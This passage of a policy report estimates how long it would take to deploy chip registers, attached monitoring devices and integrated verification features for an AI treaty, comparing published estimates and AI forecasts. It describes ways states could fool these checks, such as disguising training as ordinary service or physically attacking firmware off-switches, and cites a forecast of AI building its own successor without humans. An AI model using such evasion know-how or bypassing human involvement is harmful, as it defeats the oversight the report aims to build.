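Scher and Thiergart's two-year figure for new chips is hard to reconcile with how fast the stock grows. With the stock doubling every nine months, coverage would reach only 84% after two years even if compliant chips started shipping on the first day, which would leave no time to design them. Five years is possible, because a two-year redesign would leave three years for new chips to displace old ones, enough for 94% coverage. Scher and Thiergart assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, call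 their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

The estimates also start and end at different points. Petrie and Aarne start when a manufacturer begins active work, which leaves out any research needed beforehand. They allow for every leading design but stop at frontier use, when many old chips may still be running. The other two estimates end at saturation or "sufficiently widespread" deployment, and neither gives a percentage.

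The assumed adversary matters as much. Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years for location checks based on signal delay, whereas IAPS thought these checks could start in six months. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that might extract a chip's secret key in a laboratory, while IAPS was mainly concerned with smugglers.

The overlap between the estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because the people behind them have worked together. Aarne contributed to two of them, and Scher and Thiergart cite the CNAS report and thank Petrie for discussion or feedback. Harack and colleagues estimated a few years under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One scheme they describe relies on installing narrow-purpose verification hardware, so their estimate is closest to the one for retrofits.

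### A timetable from January 2027

Suppose that governments with authority over the main chipmakers and data centres decide in January 2027 to build a verification system, and that they grant inspectors access without long negotiations. They aim to cover 90% of the world's stock of AI computing power, which doubles every nine months in all three cases.

| Milestone | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
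| Register, inspections and location software reach 90% | July 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Attached hardware passes attack tests | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| Attached hardware reaches 90% | July 2028 | January 2030 | January 2032 |
| Manufacturers start work on integrated feature | July 2027 | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| First chips with integrated feature ship | July 2029 | July 2031 | January 2034 |
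| Integrated feature reaches 90% | January 2032 | January 2035 | October 2038 |

The first stage takes six, 12 or 24 months. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a chip register would take less than a year, and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre less than two. Location software will not work on every chip, so inspectors have to check the rest. By the end of this stage, the parties know where most chips are and can check that some stayed switched off, but they can't confirm what the other chips compute.

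Developing attached hardware and testing it against attacks takes one, two or three years, the same range Petrie and Aarne give for a tamper-evident enclosure. Making and installing the devices then takes six, 12 or 24 months. Scher and Thiergart expect mass production of sensors alone to take between many months and a couple of years.

Technicians can reach the target without modifying every old server. In the middle case, server makers install the device on all new machines from January 2029. A year later, those machines hold 60% of the world's computing power, so technicians only need to modify enough older servers to cover about three quarters of the remaining 40%.

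For integrated features, the three cases allow six months, 18 months or three years to finish a specification that outside experts have tried to break. Designing and making the first chips takes two, three or four years, and the slow case includes a missed design freeze. Displacing old chips takes 30 months under the simple formula, 42 with the delays calculated earlier, and 57 in the slow case, which assumes that 8% of new computing power never complies and that installation takes six months.

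Nvidia's release schedule could shift these dates. July 2029 would suit a revised version of Feynman, but July 2031 falls between the architecture expected around 2030 and the one after it, so the feature would have to go into a mid-generation chip or wait until about 2032.

### The critical path

A programme's critical path is the chain of tasks in which any delay postpones the final date. For attached hardware, it runs from the prototype through attack tests and manufacture to installation. In the middle case, the register is not on the critical path because it is ready a year before the first devices. Technician training is not on the path either, if it starts while engineers are still testing.

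In the middle case, specifying an integrated feature takes 18 months, producing the silicon takes another 36, and displacing older chips takes 42 more. Hiring more engineers mainly shortens the specification stage. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, so a team of 20 could finish in six months to two years. More staff can't do much to speed up test chips at the factory, and they wouldn't make customers replace their old chips sooner.

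Governments can keep negotiating the treaty's rules after engineers have finalised the circuits and factories have started making the chips. Petrie and Aarne describe a processor that accepts new rules only when a set number of named parties have signed them, for example five out of eight. A signed update can also change which parties have a vote. If owners also need a new licence every three months to keep their chips running, they can delay a rule change by at most three months.

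### Growth, a production halt and earlier research

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the middle case.

| Change | Attached hardware at 90% | Integrated feature at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | January 2030 | January 2035 |
| Stock doubles every seven months | January 2030, with more servers to modify | July 2034 |
| Chip output stays level from January 2027 | January 2030, with fewer servers to modify | December 2036 |
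| Chip production halts for good in January 2027 | July 2029 | Never |
| Research is finished before the decision | January 2028 | July 2033 |

A permanent production halt changes the outcome most, because it removes the integrated route. But it helps the attached route, because the chip stock stays at about 60 million H100-equivalents instead of growing sixteenfold by January 2030, and chip factories have spare capacity to make monitoring devices. For this reason, the table uses an assumed six months for manufacture and installation instead of twelve.

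A temporary halt in chip production could remove legacy chips sooner. If factories stopped in January 2027 and resumed in July 2031 with compliant chips only, and every chip wore out after exactly five years, the last legacy chip would stop working at the end of 2031, three years before the middle date. In practice, owners who couldn't buy new chips would keep their old ones running for longer. The world would also go four and a half years without new accelerators, and governments would accept that only if they were very frightened.

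Stock growth affects only the integrated date. Faster growth brings it forward by six months, while level output delays it by almost two years. The delay is more likely, because the middle case needs growth to continue until 2035. Petrie and Aarne doubt that growth can continue at this pace after 2030, since AI would start to use a significant share of the world's electricity. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 1.6 times more efficient each year (the figure Scher and Thiergart cite), electricity use grows by more than half each year. By January 2035 it would be 35 times its level at the start of 2027.

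Starting research earlier brings the integrated date forward by 18 months and the attached date by two years. It is the only one of these changes that a research funder can make without an agreement. It is nearly too late for this to help if governments decide as early as January 2027, but if they decide in 2029, tested devices could be ready to manufacture by then.

### How the dates compare with AI forecasts

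Forecasts of AI progress differ by far more than the seven years between the fast and slow dates for integrated features. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). In July 2026, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032.

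Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reported median forecasts for the arrival of general AI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition of general AI is demanding, as the AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation.

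These dates describe different events, so the sources disagree less than they seem to. Clark and OpenAI know the newest systems well, but they have a commercial interest in them, and OpenAI's date is a goal. The institute's forecasters have less of a stake, though the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

If Clark is right, the parties could have a register and inspectors by the end of 2028, but they would have attached hardware by then only in the fast case. By October 2032, attached hardware would cover 90% of computing power in all three cases, and integrated features would cover 90% in the fast case. By 2047, everything in the slow timetable would have been working for more than eight years.

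In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Such evaluators need access to staff and computers but no new chips, so they could start in the first stage. A state that wants proof that a foreign rival has slowed down also needs attached hardware, which arrives between 2028 and 2032.

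### Whether redesign comes too late to matter

If the early forecasts are right, most of the work on new chips will finish after the decisions it was meant to inform. In the middle case, the first compliant chip ships in July 2031, two and a half years after the end of Clark's forecast. Few engineers know how to secure accelerators, and those who spend the next few years on a chip for the 2030s can't also work on retrofits for 2028.

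Ansari also expects chip production to stay concentrated enough for a mandate only until about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. Compliant chips would enter production just before 2032 on the middle timetable and a year or more after it on the slow one.

One reply is that retrofitting existing chips and designing new ones involve overlapping work. Petrie and Aarne expect engineers to be able to reuse circuits, code and algorithms from a retrofitted network card in other guarantee processors. Chip designers can also learn which weaknesses to avoid from attack tests on an attached device. The two routes can therefore share the first year or two of work, and choosing between them becomes expensive only when a manufacturer starts work on the silicon.

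A second reply is that governments could have the feature installed before they need it. CNAS points out that nobody has to switch it on immediately. If manufacturers added a dormant feature in 2029 or 2030 for export control or to protect customers' models, a large share of chips could already comply when a treaty was signed in 2033. But buyers may distrust a dormant control.

The objection is sound for any agreement that must work before about 2030, which can't rely on integrated features even in the fast case. Redesign could still be worthwhile, because a treaty would probably have to last for decades, and attached devices become less effective as smaller amounts of computing power become dangerous. If the late forecasters are right, there is also time to do the redesign properly.

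### Whether hurried retrofits give false assurance

A weak device may be worse than none if governments trust it. Ansari warns that a false sense of security can delay work on stronger mechanisms. He cites software that recognised AI training from measurements such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. But nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

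Training might be easy to disguise as ordinary service. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and answering users' questions uses 20%. An operator could slow training until it also uses 20%. The run would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which a determined state might accept.

Firmware has a similar weakness. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a firmware off-switch is the fastest hardware-backed option, but a sophisticated physical attack on a single point might defeat it. The paper's stronger alternative, the licensing blocks described earlier, requires new chips.

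Waiting for new chips doesn't remove the problem either. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examined ways to check that a factory has made a chip as designed and found that no single technique gives enough protection. A redesigned chip could therefore mislead inspectors too, and fixing a flaw in its circuits would be much harder than replacing a faulty attached device.

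A weak retrofit does harm when the parties relax other safeguards because of it, for example by sending inspectors home or allowing larger clusters. If inspections and limits stay as they were, the device can only add information. Governments could write an agreement that permits each relaxation only after the device has survived a specified set of attacks. They would also have to resist pressure from owners, who will want fewer inspections as soon as they have paid for the hardware.

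Rushing the tests also risks delaying installation. In the middle case, if engineers skip one year of testing, they finish installation in January 2029. If someone then finds a flaw that software can't fix, redesigning the device takes a year and making and installing the new version takes another, so installation finishes in January 2031. Skipping the year of testing saves time on average only if the chance of such a flaw is below 50%. This calculation leaves out any cheating that the flawed device missed.

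Installing an early version at a few sites would be a better use of the time, because it would expose problems with heat, maintenance and false alarms while testers continue to attack the design. No government would have to rely on its readings.

### Work that must start before an agreement

Some tasks take so long that governments need to start them before signing an agreement. The list below draws mainly on one by Scher and Thiergart, with additions from CNAS, Ansari, and Petrie and Aarne. Prototypes come first because both kinds of hardware depend on them.

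- **Prototypes and attacks on them.** Petrie and Aarne estimate two to ten person-years for a tamper-evident enclosure, and about 24 for a reliable way to record and check what a group of accelerators computes. CNAS suggests a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security of today's AI chips, which one government could offer on its own.
- **A data centre that rivals trust.** Verifiers need somewhere to rerun declared work without leaking secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that this may require a new building in a neutral country and years of joint work, because any supplier could have hidden a back door in the chips.
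- **A register of existing chips.** Governments can require large owners to report their chips now. They can also offer tax breaks to universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres, or give them cheap access to shared machines so that they don't buy their own.
- **Supply-chain records and common standards.** Authorities need to know which factories can make accelerators before they can rule out secret production. Ansari recommends that countries start coordinating now on chip registers, on identity checks for customers who rent computing power, and on security specifications for hardware.
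- **Space in the next chip architecture.** Someone has to bring manufacturers a specification before they freeze the design expected around 2030. CNAS proposes that the US government promise access to export markets to companies that build in agreed security features, which would give them a reason to start without public money.
- **Protection of model weights.** If someone steals a model, the verifier can no longer find every machine that runs it. Scher and Thiergart warn that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop.
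- **Chips that can run models but not train them.** Scher and Thiergart allow at least two years to develop and test such chips, plus time for mass production. They also think it may prove impossible to stop a skilled state from training on them, so this is a more speculative investment than the others.
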